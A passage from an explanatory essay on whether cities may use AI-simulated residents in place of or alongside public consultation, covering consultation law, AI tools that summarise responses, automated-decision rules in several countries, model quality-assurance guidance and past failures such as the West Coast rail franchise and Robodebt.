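The duty to consult does not stop a city from simulating its residents. Officials can usually choose between a traffic model, a poll and a set of personas as evidence without anyone having a right to be included. But when the law requires them to consult "interested persons", "the public" or an Indigenous people with a claim, those are real people who are entitled to a hearing. A general instruction to base a plan on good evidence gives nobody that right, although other rules may govern the quality of the evidence.

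A Singaporean officer who tries out a draft announcement on Echo is replacing at most a focus group. An American agency that simulates reactions to a general statement of policy isn't avoiding a required consultation, because section 553 exempts such statements from notice and comment. The Aarhus rules are stricter. They require less of authorities when they prepare environmental policies than when they prepare plans, but the committee still found that inviting only selected stakeholders isn't enough.

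The duty to consult can apply to one part of a project and not another. The city might use personas quite freely to choose survey questions and still have to consult residents on the charge itself.

### Simulating before consulting

If the invented city has a duty to consult and must follow the Gunning principles, a simulation could improve the consultation. Haringey might have noticed its mistake if it had given personas the draft document and asked which options were missing. It would probably have learned less by asking them the document's own question about how to share out the cut.

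Officials may make up their minds too soon. In the invented city, the director signs the plan before anyone has consulted residents. If her signature only sends a draft to the council, the proposal may still be at a formative stage, since an authority is allowed to have a preferred option. If it commits the city, any later consultation comes too late, however well the city runs it. A signed contract for cameras or an announced starting date would be strong evidence that the city had already decided.

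In a Dutch case under the Aarhus Convention, the public could comment on a draft that contained an increased target, but the national government and the provinces had already agreed on that target. The committee considered that this left no realistic option of rejecting it. A simulated majority isn't an agreement between governments, but a council leader who has told reporters that 62% of residents are in favour of a plan will find it awkward to back down when residents write in to object.

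The figure could also affect how the director reads those letters. If 70% of them oppose the charge, she may attribute that to the usual complainers, because the simulation showed majority support. Letter writers aren't a representative sample, but the 62% doesn't measure residents' opinions either. And the letter about the dialysis clinic would matter even if its writer were the only person in the city who objected.

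#### Telling residents about the simulation

An English city's duty to disclose the simulation probably depends on how the city used it. If personas only helped to reword a confusing question, residents can respond properly without knowing about them. But if the department simulated three prices and dropped two because the personas disliked them, the simulation is one of the reasons for the proposal. Lord Wilson held that fairness may require an authority to consult on options it has discarded, and in Haringey's case to explain briefly why it had discarded them. The department would find it hard to explain the two dropped prices without mentioning the personas.

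The case for disclosure is stronger under the Aarhus Convention. An authority must normally make available the main reports and advice it has received, and the economic analyses and assumptions it will use. It would therefore have difficulty leaving out a supplier's report that was included in the director's briefing. The supplier might invoke the Convention's exception for commercial confidentiality to protect its personas, so before signing the contract, a city would do well to secure the right to publish them.

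Even for the weakest Indigenous claims in Canada, a government may have to disclose information as well as give notice. The text of Section 553 requires less, only a notice containing the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues, but American courts have often required agencies to reveal technical data they relied on.

Disclosing simulation results can itself do some harm. If a consultation document opens with "62% of simulated residents support this charge", real residents may decide there is no point in replying. The city could put the result in an annex, with the prompts and any validation.

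### Simulating instead of consulting

A simulation alone almost certainly doesn't meet a duty to consult. Personas aren't interested persons or members of the public, and they can't supply the patient's appointment letter. The trade publication eWEEK recommends that synthetic publics never replace public input that a statute requires. Its opinion has no legal force, but it fits the wording of all four sets of rules.

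Ordinary consultations draw mostly people with time and strong feelings, and an advocate of simulation could argue that a simulation at least includes the cleaner who drives in at five in the morning. But including her in a simulation doesn't help the city in court, because she has a right to be heard and the city still hasn't heard from her.

Where no duty to consult applies, the city can lawfully rely on a simulation alone. The remaining objections are that the simulation may be poor evidence and that people may have a moral claim to a say.

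### Filling in for people who did not reply

A more tempting use comes after the consultation closes. Suppose 1,000 residents have replied, of whom 300 support the charge, and the department notices that hardly any of them work night shifts. It asks its supplier for 500 personas of night-shift workers, and 400 of those are in favour. Adding them in gives

(300 + 400) / (1,000 + 500) ≈ 0.47,

so support has gone from 30% to 47%. Had the department ordered 2,000 personas with the same opinions, the total would have been 1,900 out of 3,000, or 63%. The city could get a majority by choosing how many personas to buy.

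Pollsters adjust for groups that answer less often by giving more weight to the real answers they get from members of those groups. Here there are hardly any such answers to weight. In the tests against real surveys, models were also least accurate for people with little education or low incomes, who are often missing from consultations.

The city has to give people a fair opportunity to respond, but the law doesn't require it to get a reply from every group. The Supreme Court of Canada likewise asks governments for reasonable efforts, not perfection. If night-shift workers didn't reply, it would help to find out whether the notice reached them. The city could extend the deadline and send somebody to the bus depot at five in the morning.

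The city could also report the simulated answers separately, labelled as a prediction about people who hadn't replied. This would at least remind councillors who was missing. If the city merges them with the real responses, councillors can't conscientiously consider what residents said, because they can't tell which answers came from residents.

### Software that reads real responses

Some British government consultations attract more than 100,000 responses, so considering every one is difficult even when all the consultees are real. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help. For each question, it drafts a list of themes that officials can change, then matches every response to the themes. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the tool's first live test, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

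Six reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned, typically spending 23 seconds on a response, and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. That is close to the rate in an earlier evaluation, where two human reviewers chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. Consult's F1 score was 0.76, on a measure that is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a tool misses themes or adds wrong ones.

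The reviewers saw Consult's answers before giving their own, so they may sometimes have agreed out of deference. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two tests of the department's own tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses. The tool scored 0.75 against themes that people had assigned independently, and 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but automation bias would also raise the second score.

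Consult was poor at detecting themes missing from its list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. Sometimes the reviewers had found a new theme, but in other cases they had overlooked an existing one or wanted to mark a negative response. Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts. Corrections moved most themes by about one place or less, though on one question the two most common themes swapped places.

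That is probably good enough for finding out what people most often raise. But a point can matter even if only one person makes it, and there may be only one letter about the dialysis clinic. The transport department's tool looks for rare themes as well as common ones, and staff read a random sample of responses before they approve the list of themes. If they read 200 out of 10,000, any particular letter has a 2% chance of being in the sample. Purely human analysis can have the same problem, because analysts of large consultations sometimes read only a sample.

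Views differ somewhat on what the duty to consider responses requires when AI summarises them. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says decision-makers don't have to read every one of thousands of responses, but an AI summary must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points. The Consultation Institute, which advises public bodies, is stricter. It says that if the summary omits or mischaracterises what people said, the decision-maker hasn't conscientiously considered their responses.

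Most summaries written by people would also fail the stricter standard if it were taken literally. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, published its official record of Consult in May 2025. In a test for that record, human labellers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping all or part of one. A more workable standard is whether a point that could have changed the decision reached the person deciding. DSIT treated the question as unsettled, and its record mentions legal concerns about using AI while making sure that officials appropriately read and consider all responses.

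The Japanese company Fujitsu has tried something similar with a central government agency. According to the company's account in Electronics Media, its language model sorted and summarised roughly 120,000 characters of past public comments in about 10 minutes. When also given a draft law, the model matched more than 80% of the opinions to the right clause. That would save officials a lot of tedious work, but nearly one in five opinions could still be filed under the wrong clause, and the official responsible for the right one might never see them. The trial used comments from an earlier consultation, so these errors didn't stop anyone from being heard.

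English planning authorities have used a comparable tool, PlanAI, on consultations about local plans. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the housing and local government ministry, reports that PlanAI cut one stage of the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments to process, found that the tool attached some of them to the wrong policies. In Greater Cambridge, about 5% of people opted out of AI summarising, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

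To test Consult, its developers also had personas write responses on themes chosen in advance, so they could see which themes the tool missed. This is a sensible use of personas, and it doesn't replace anyone in a consultation, but it may overstate the tool's accuracy. The Department for Transport cites research in which language models were much better at finding themes in AI-written responses than in those written by people.

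## Official guidance on automated decisions and on models

Consultation law lets residents respond to a proposal but mostly leaves officials free to choose the software used to prepare it. Two other sets of rules apply to that software. Rules on automated decisions protect people when a computer helps to decide about their benefit, permit or loan. Guidance on models covers how officials should check the forecasts and estimates behind their policies. A simulation of residents' opinions is a model but usually isn't an automated decision, so it falls mainly under the guidance on models, which gives the public far fewer rights.

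Most of these instruments bind national governments rather than cities. This section describes what each would require if it applied to the invented city's transport department and its 62% figure.

### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019 and has required new systems to comply since April 2020, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It applies when a system helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

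Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. The director's signature would therefore not exempt the system.

The directive covers decisions and assessments about clients, the people and businesses that a department serves. The guide's examples are things like permits, benefits and entry to Canada. Her decision on a road charge would affect drivers' interests, as an administrative decision does, but it isn't about anyone in particular, so the directive probably wouldn't cover it. Research, brainstorming and drafting documents are normally outside it too. The guide suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions, so the transport department could choose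 whether to apply the directive to its simulation.

A department that complied would have to complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, determines which of four impact levels a system falls into, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Earning at least 80% of the safeguard points reduces the risk score by 15%.

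Suppose a project has 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which makes it Level III, or high impact. If the department also earns 62 safeguard points, just over 80%, the score becomes

0.85 × 90 / 169 ≈ 45%,

and the project drops to Level II.

The drop to a lower level loosens the requirements for human involvement and approval. In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level II system could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a person had to make the final decision, and the head of the department had to approve the system before it was used. Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

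The scoring is poorly suited to a new technique. The instructions tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that had never compared its personas with real residents could therefore get a lower risk score than one that had made the comparison and found problems.

Other parts of the directive would have helped the city. The questionnaire asks for the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, and the department must publish the results. The 2023 text also required the government to keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outside reviewers audit it. A supplier that refused to let anyone inspect its personas could not have met that condition.

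The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and senior officials' accountability. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* gives June 2026 as the deadline for compliance, so the new requirements should be in force by December 2026.

Canada has also published an early version of a register of federal AI systems. Officials compiled it from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, responses to access-to-information requests and other existing sources. The register isn't limited to automated decisions, so it could list a policy simulation that had no impact assessment, which would at least let residents know that the simulation existed.

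### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Typical examples are checking whether someone is creditworthy before approving a loan and running automated aptitude tests on job applicants (Privacy Laws & Business, 2025). *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the article to an €825 million fine for Uber.

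The rule was hard to apply to lending, because one company often calculates the credit score and another makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in the case of a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied her score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA replied that it only provided information and its clients made the decisions.

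The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision and the lender had not seen how the score was calculated.

In the invented city, too, the supplier produces a figure by a method that the director can't see, and the director relies on it and signs. If she draws strongly on the 62%, then by the reasoning in SCHUFA the simulation's result would itself count as the decision, despite her signature. But no resident could use the ruling to demand an explanation, because the 62% isn't a judgement about any of them, whereas SCHUFA's score was about one woman whose loan depended on it.

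A simulation made from personal digital twins would contain predictions about real individuals, and the GDPR's general rules would govern how the supplier got and used their data. Article 22 still wouldn't apply to the road charge, because the city would be setting one price for everyone. If the city used the twins to decide which residents deserved a discount, it would be making decisions about individuals.

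### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems. The assessment must set out the groups likely to be affected, the harm they might suffer, the arrangements for human oversight and the steps to take if something goes wrong.

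An assessment like that would be useful for a simulated public because it would require the transport department to think about low-paid shift workers before ordering any personas. But the Act's main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and doesn't include preparing a transport charge.

The list does include AI meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums. If the city put the charge to a referendum and used personas to find the slogan that would win the most votes, that use would come closer to being covered. But the Act exempts systems whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign, and lawyers could argue about whether a slogan chosen with the help of personas counts as the system's output.

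None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. Agent Liability EU, a website that tracks the Act, predicted that the rights assessments would be delayed too. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Until December 2027, even a city that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do an Article 27 assessment.

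### Britain's rules on decisions

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force (Hogan Lovells, *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*). The data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the rules apply if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The guidance was still unfinished in November, when the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, listed it as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

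Under the draft, human reviewers should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. A director who read only the first page of a briefing would probably not meet this standard, but the rules still wouldn't cover the road charge, because it isn't a decision about a person.

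The rules might not protect even a driver who gets a penalty notice. The draft lists fines and charges among the decisions with legal effects. But under the draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making its own decision. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the others. A camera system that compares number plates with a list of payments arguably does the same. Canada's guide has a similar exception for systems that apply straightforward criteria set by law.

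Both exceptions are reasonable if people exercised their judgement when they wrote the rule. In the invented city, the simulation influenced that stage. The department may have chosen the price and the boundary of the zone because personas gave favourable responses, and a camera then applies them mechanically. The driver can still appeal in the ordinary way. But she may have no automated-decision rights over the penalty, and nobody has such rights over the simulation that helped to set the price.

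#### Transparency records

Another British rule, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is better suited to a simulated public. It requires central government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public. The record describes how the tool works, what it is for and who is responsible for it. The standard also covers decisions that aren't about one person, as DSIT's record of Consult shows.

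A central department that used personas to choose between three prices would therefore probably have to publish a record. It is less clear whether it would have to if it had used them only to improve the wording of a survey. Councils can publish records but don't have to, so the invented city could choose not to.

The British government's *AI Playbook*, from February 2025, advises officials on any use of AI. One of its ten principles is to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. For a plan, those stages would presumably include choosing the questions and prices as well as signing off the final version. The playbook is only advice, so a resident who thinks officials ignored it can't appeal on that ground alone.

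### The United States and Australia

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, used a different criterion for imposing extra requirements. They applied to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people overseeing them and offer those affected a way to seek human review or appeal.

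This could cover some plans. If a federal agency closed rural clinics mainly because a simulated public preferred larger hospitals, the decision would affect people's access to an important service. The case for covering a road charge is weaker. An official could also say that the simulation was one input among several, not a principal basis for the decision, which would be hard to disprove unless the agency had recorded how it used the results. The memorandum also told agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, which could reveal a simulation even if it didn't qualify as high-impact.

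A narrower duty takes effect in Australia on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by its Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make with computer programs. The duty applies if the programs use personal information and the decisions could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It wouldn't cover the city's simulation, because personas built from census totals don't use any identifiable resident's information. The federal government has also consulted on a wider legal framework for automated decisions by its agencies.

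### The Aqua Book

Guidance on models applies whether or not a decision concerns an individual. The main British text is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (second edition, 2025). It covers all the analysis that officials use to make decisions, whatever the method, and is meant for anyone who commissions, uses, carries out or checks such work. The official guidance *Quality assuring analysis* applies the book's checks to anything that takes an input, processes it and produces an output, including calculations on the back of a napkin. The checks therefore also apply to a simulation with 2,000 personas.

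The book distinguishes four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis.
- The analyst carries it out.
- The assurer checks it independently.
- The approver scrutinises the work of both analyst and assurer.

*Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, Best Practice and Impact's draft of the chapter on these roles, allows one person to hold several when the work is quick or simple, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

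In the invented city, the transport department is the commissioner. The supplier and the employee who turned the supplier's report into a briefing are the analysts. The director could be the approver, but nobody is the assurer. A certificate from the supplier that it had checked its own personas wouldn't be enough, because the book requires some formal assurance by someone independent of the analyst.

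That requirement is mandatory. The book uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that officials must either follow or explain not following, and "may" for things that are merely a good idea. All analysis "shall" be assured. Analysis with a significant effect on the public "may" require more assurance, whereas a previously untried method "requires" it. If the choice of verbs is deliberate, the novelty of a simulated public is a stronger reason for extra scrutiny than its effect on a whole city.

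A simulation should also need less checking if it is one part of a broad body of evidence than if the plan depends mainly on it. This is sensible, but it gives the department a reason to play down the importance of the 62% to the assurer, even if that figure is on the first page of the director's briefing.

#### Checking a persona simulation

Officials must verify and validate their analysis. Verification shows that the analysis meets its specification. For the road charge, an assurer would confirm that the supplier had created 2,000 personas, that their ages and occupations matched the city's, and that 62% of the answers were in favour. The simulation could pass these checks and still be badly wrong about residents.

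The Aqua Book defines validation broadly, as checking that the analysis suits its intended use. When the analysis estimates a percentage of support, comparing that estimate with real people's views is surely the most important part of validation.

The book says this kind of checking is difficult for AI. It usually treats AI models as "black boxes", systems whose inner workings people can't see or easily explain, and it counts proprietary models as black boxes too. The second edition adds guidance on assuring these models and on working with contractors. One of its examples of assurance is reconciling the results with an independent source. For a simulated public, that source would be an old or new survey of the city's residents.

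Its most useful tools for accountability may be its logs of assumptions and decisions. The assumptions log should describe each assumption and its estimated effect, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The decisions log should record the same details for each decision, except the estimated effect. Luo and colleagues want very similar information on the official record. With good logs, an auditor could find out who decided to test one price, who left out the buses and who approved the wording.

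The book doesn't give residents the right to see these logs. It lists acceptance by the commissioners, but not by the people affected, among the qualities of good analysis. Openness is one of its aims, and it offers guidance on publishing models, so a department could put everything online. If the department didn't, a resident would have to use freedom of information law or persuade a councillor to ask.

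The book also has limited formal reach. The government's *Quality assurance maturity model* (2025), which helps organisations judge how well they follow the book, is for departments and arm's-length bodies in England. A council can adopt the four roles voluntarily, but a small council may struggle to find an assurer who understands language models.

### The Commission's questions for policymakers

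In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a leaflet of questions for people who are shown the results of a simulation model (Smits, Listorti and colleagues, 2023). The questions are meant to help them judge whether a model is the right tool for a policy question and interpret its results correctly. They cover the data, the assumptions, the quality of the model and the reliability of its results, according to *Using models for policymaking* from INGSA, an international network on science advice to governments.

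Those headings work quite well for the road charge. On data, the director could ask whether the personas contain any resident's opinion or only census facts. On assumptions, she could ask why the supplier treats one answer per persona as a sample of what similar people think. On quality and reliability, she could ask about past errors on similar topics and whether another language model would have produced the same majority.

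The leaflet was written for simulations in areas such as climate change, healthcare and pandemics. Such models can be very uncertain, but their equations usually describe something in the world, such as how a virus spreads. A persona has no comparable equation for how a shift worker forms a view on a road charge. A director could therefore get full and honest answers about the simulation's design and still not know whether to believe it.

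The leaflet treats scrutiny by the public, as well as by policymakers and researchers, as essential to trust. Elkins and Sierra make the same case in *Citizens must be able to interrogate data-driven policy decisions*. They cite an estimate by a director at the Joint Research Centre that one in three EU decisions now relies on some form of modelling. If that is right, rules that apply only to decisions about individuals miss a large share of the government decisions that computers inform.

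The Commission has a public inventory of the models it uses. The Joint Research Centre's entry for the GAINS model explains how the model estimates the costs and benefits of ways to reduce emissions, and names the EU policies officials have used it for. A similar entry for a simulation of citizens would give residents somewhere to start. But a question in a leaflet doesn't create a legal duty to answer it, and a citizen who finds a poor model in the inventory can't require the Commission to stop using it.

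### Which rules reach the road charge

Each instrument in the table is assumed to bind the invented city. The table omits the Australian duty because that duty concerns only what a privacy policy must contain.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who must act | What the public can see | Does it cover the 62%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A system helps to decide about a client | A named senior official | The impact assessment | Only if the city volunteers |
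| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision about a person without meaningful human involvement | The organisation using the data | An explanation, for that person | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Use in a listed area | The maker and the user of the system | An entry in an EU database, for most public bodies | Almost certainly not |
| UK decision rules | A significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement | The organisation using the data | An explanation, for that person | No |
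| UK transparency records | Significant influence on a decision with public effect | The department | A record of the tool | Probably |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | The agency | A list of AI uses | Arguably |
| Aqua Book | Any government analysis | Commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver | Whatever the department publishes | Yes |
| Commission leaflet | A simulation model used for policy | Whoever is shown the results | An inventory of the Commission's models | Yes |

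Rules on automated decisions mostly do not cover simulated publics. Article 22 and its British replacement apply only when somebody makes a decision about a person, and Canada's directive applies only when there is a client. The AI Act does not cover the simulation because this use is not on its list. Lawmakers could add it without changing what the Act means by a decision.

British transparency records show that the gap can be avoided. Central departments must publish a record when a tool influences a decision. These records only inform the public, however. A resident who reads that a department relied on unvalidated personas can complain to her representative or a journalist, but the transparency standard gives her no right to a correction.

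Stronger individual rights help when the mistake is in one person's file, because a reviewer can correct it. They would help less with the 62%, since the department would send the same letter to every resident who demanded a personal explanation. For that figure, residents need publication early enough to use in the consultation and an independent check. A city could come fairly close to providing both by combining Canada's published assessment, signed by a named official, with the Aqua Book's separate assurer.

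### The OECD on simulated citizens

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* predicts that tools for simulating citizens will soon be available, similar to the personas companies already use in market research. It warns that governments may come to think they no longer need to consult people, and concludes that they should not treat simulations as a substitute for their duty to involve citizens.

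It does allow that synthetic citizens could be useful in very specific contexts, such as representing future generations in long-term policy. This exception is appealing because people who haven't been born can't be consulted, so the persona doesn't take anyone's place. But nobody can check its answers against theirs. Whoever writes the persona's profile decides what future people will care about, and an official could easily give it her own views. Officials might do best to use it as a reminder to discuss the long term, without reporting percentages from it.

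The OECD warns about simulations, but it also counts excessive caution about AI as a risk. AI can help governments reach more people, summarise what they say and respond sooner, and a city that avoids it entirely may be unable to afford any participation process.

Its more practical complaint is that governments often lack usable guidance, and national AI strategies tend to stop at general principles. The OECD examined 50 cases of AI in citizen participation. Most were local, and 32 were pilots or one-off initiatives. Local governments also have some of the largest gaps in AI skills, which can lead them to use outside suppliers and become dependent on one. So the invented city would be fairly typical if it bought its personas from a company and had no staff who could test them.

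### Rules on synthetic respondents

Government analysts already have to check AI personas, even without a special rule on them. The Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025) requires independent assurance of all analysis, including silicon samples. Its catalogue entry names members of the Government Statistical Service as its audience.

Survey associations regulate mainly through disclosure. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research requires members to disclose, among other things, who paid for a poll, the exact wording of the questions and how they recruited the sample. The road-charge supplier could easily provide the first two. For the third, it would have to describe its profiles and language model and state that it had recruited nobody, which would by itself stop a councillor from mistaking the 62% for a poll result.

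Survey firms give more specific advice. NORC runs panels of real respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion stated in the title of its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Verian shares that interest. Its position paper binds nobody outside the company, but it is detailed enough for a city to copy into a contract.

Verian accepts synthetic respondents for finding confusing questions before a pilot with real people, and for early tests of messages and designs if little is at stake, the audience is the general population and there are plenty of past studies for comparison. It insists on surveying real people for decisions with a major impact or a large budget. A road charge would have a major impact and probably a large budget. Verian also wants researchers to keep dated records of the prompts and model they used, and to test how much the results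 change when the settings change.

Verian would also let researchers "cautiously" add synthetic respondents to small subgroups in real data, which is harder to defend. The same paper warns that synthetic samples make unfairness worse where no reliable data exist on seldom-heard groups. The two positions are compatible if a survey already includes enough real members of the group to show what they think. But a department is most likely to want synthetic respondents when it has hardly any real ones, as with the night-shift workers in the invented city.

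## Inquiries and court rulings after models failed

Official guidance such as the Aqua Book sets out who should check a model, and past failures show who had to answer for it when the checks went wrong. The cases below concern a rail contract, nitrogen permits, welfare debts, power station emissions and two recent documents containing errors made by generative AI. None involved a simulated public, but the people who made the decisions, like the director of transport, relied on results that somebody else had produced.

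### The West Coast rail franchise

On 15 August 2012, Britain's transport department said it intended to let the company First run trains on the West Coast Main Line for more than 13 years. Virgin, a losing bidder, challenged the decision in court. On 3 October the transport secretary cancelled the competition because of technical flaws, and then asked Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica, to find out what had gone wrong.

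The flaws concerned the emergency loans that the Department for Transport could ask the owners of rail franchise companies to promise, because those companies usually have little capital of their own. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes how officials decided on the size of these loans. They had a computer model that tested a bid against 500 economic scenarios, and they told bidders they would require a loan large enough to keep the risk of default below a certain level, which they set internally at 4.4%. But they had built the model to calibrate a different part of the contract, and they didn't give it to the bidders, partly because they feared a challenge to its assumptions.

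Officials also mistook the model's loan figures, which were in 2010 prices, for cash amounts, making the loans nearly 50% too small. They also used inconsistent estimates of how strongly rail revenue depends on the economy. The model used an elasticity of 1.4, while the guidance for bidders used 1.8 to adjust their revenue forecasts. If the economy shrank by 5%, revenue would fall by about 7% with the lower figure and about 9% with the higher one. The accountants Ernst & Young estimated that with the higher figure, the loans the department requested would have left a default risk of around 30%.

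A committee of senior officials then departed from the published method and used its own judgement, asking for loans of £190 million from First and £40 million from Virgin. But the rail minister's briefing stated that the loans had been calculated to keep the risk of default at 4.4%, and she approved the award. She could not tell from the figure how officials had arrived at it, and the same is true for someone who reads "62% support" on the first page of a briefing.

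Laidlaw held the department responsible, not its outside advisers. The consultancy Atkins had raised concerns at least three times, and the law firm Eversheds had warned the project leader and the department's own lawyers about the committee's approach. Laidlaw found it hard to decide whether Eversheds should have gone to someone more senior, but concluded that the department was responsible for passing the warning up. The supplier in the invented city could similarly protect itself by stating in writing that it had never compared its personas with real residents. The analyst would then have to explain why the briefing omitted this warning.

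The department gave its fullest account to this inquiry, which it had set up itself. The inquiry named no officials and made no findings about their individual conduct. It couldn't compel anyone to hand over documents, and the department told it not to ask officials about their personal accountability because that might prejudice separate personnel investigations. The UK Parliament's *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published* points out that Laidlaw and Ed Smith, who assisted him, also sat on the department's board.

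Other bodies were more independent. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) used the same evidence and criticised unclear roles and inadequate quality assurance. Parliament's Transport Committee wanted the transport secretary to explain what ministers should learn from the failure.

#### The Macpherson review

The failure also led to a government-wide review of models. According to HM Treasury, the heads of the civil service commissioned it in October 2012. Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, led it. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) called for a single named senior owner for each business-critical model throughout its life. The Treasury then set up a working group to write guidance, as the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022)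 recounts, and the Aqua Book followed.

With a named owner, the invented city's council would know whom to summon. But a simulation that a department buys for a single briefing might never be listed as a business-critical model. The rail model shows how this can happen, because officials designed it for one purpose and later used it for a more important one.

### Nitrogen permits in the Netherlands

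Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry damages many Dutch nature reserves. In 2015 the government introduced a programme that forecast a decline in the nitrogen settling on the reserves and allowed new farms, roads and housing to use up part of that decline. Applicants had to calculate their projects' effects with the government's AERIUS software. A volunteer group that helps look after a peat bog challenged the permits of six livestock farms, including one for nearly 8,000 fattening pigs.

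The case went to the Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court. The volunteers complained that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions and calculations behind the programme and AERIUS. In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the judges accepted that partly automated decisions could be efficient, but said that people who can't see the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision face a "black box" and are at a disadvantage in court. The ministers therefore had to publish this information in good time, without waiting for a request, so that people could check it or have an expert do so. The judges needed the same information to decide whether the permits were lawful.

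Projects that added no more than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare a year needed no permit, because officials had calculated that together they would do no harm. The officials had never published these calculations. They had explained them in July 2016 at a meeting with experts who advise the courts, but had not invited the volunteers, and the slides didn't contain the calculations. The judges held that neither they nor the volunteers could assess the threshold.

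The programme also assumed that nitrogen levels would keep falling, although measured ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The judges told the ministers to explain why they still relied on the expected decline.

RIVM, the public health institute that took over management of AERIUS, found that the software worked correctly. This finding is compatible with the ruling, which concerned whether outsiders could check the programme's reasoning.

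The judges ordered the ministers to repair the defects but left the permits in force while asking the EU's Court of Justice whether the programme was legal. In May 2019 they ruled that the government could no longer use the programme to grant permits, because it violated European nature law by counting on future improvements that weren't certain. The judges did not assess the personal conduct of any minister or official in either ruling.

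Still, by challenging individual permits, the volunteers got a court to examine the national model behind them. A driver with a penalty notice probably couldn't do the same. Nature law helped because it allowed a permit only if there was no reasonable doubt that the reserves would be safe. A road charge doesn't have to pass any comparable test of public support, so a court might not require a city to publish its simulation in the same detail. Lawyers were slow to take up this part of the ruling, and Benhadi (2019) complained in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* that the Dutch legal literature had wrongly ignored it.

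### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to find people it might have overpaid in benefits. The system divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government demanded money back unless the person showed that the report was correct.

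Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income. The system spreads her earnings over the whole tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If that much income would have reduced her benefit by A$450, the supposed debt is

13 × 450 = A$5,850,

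although she owes nothing. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

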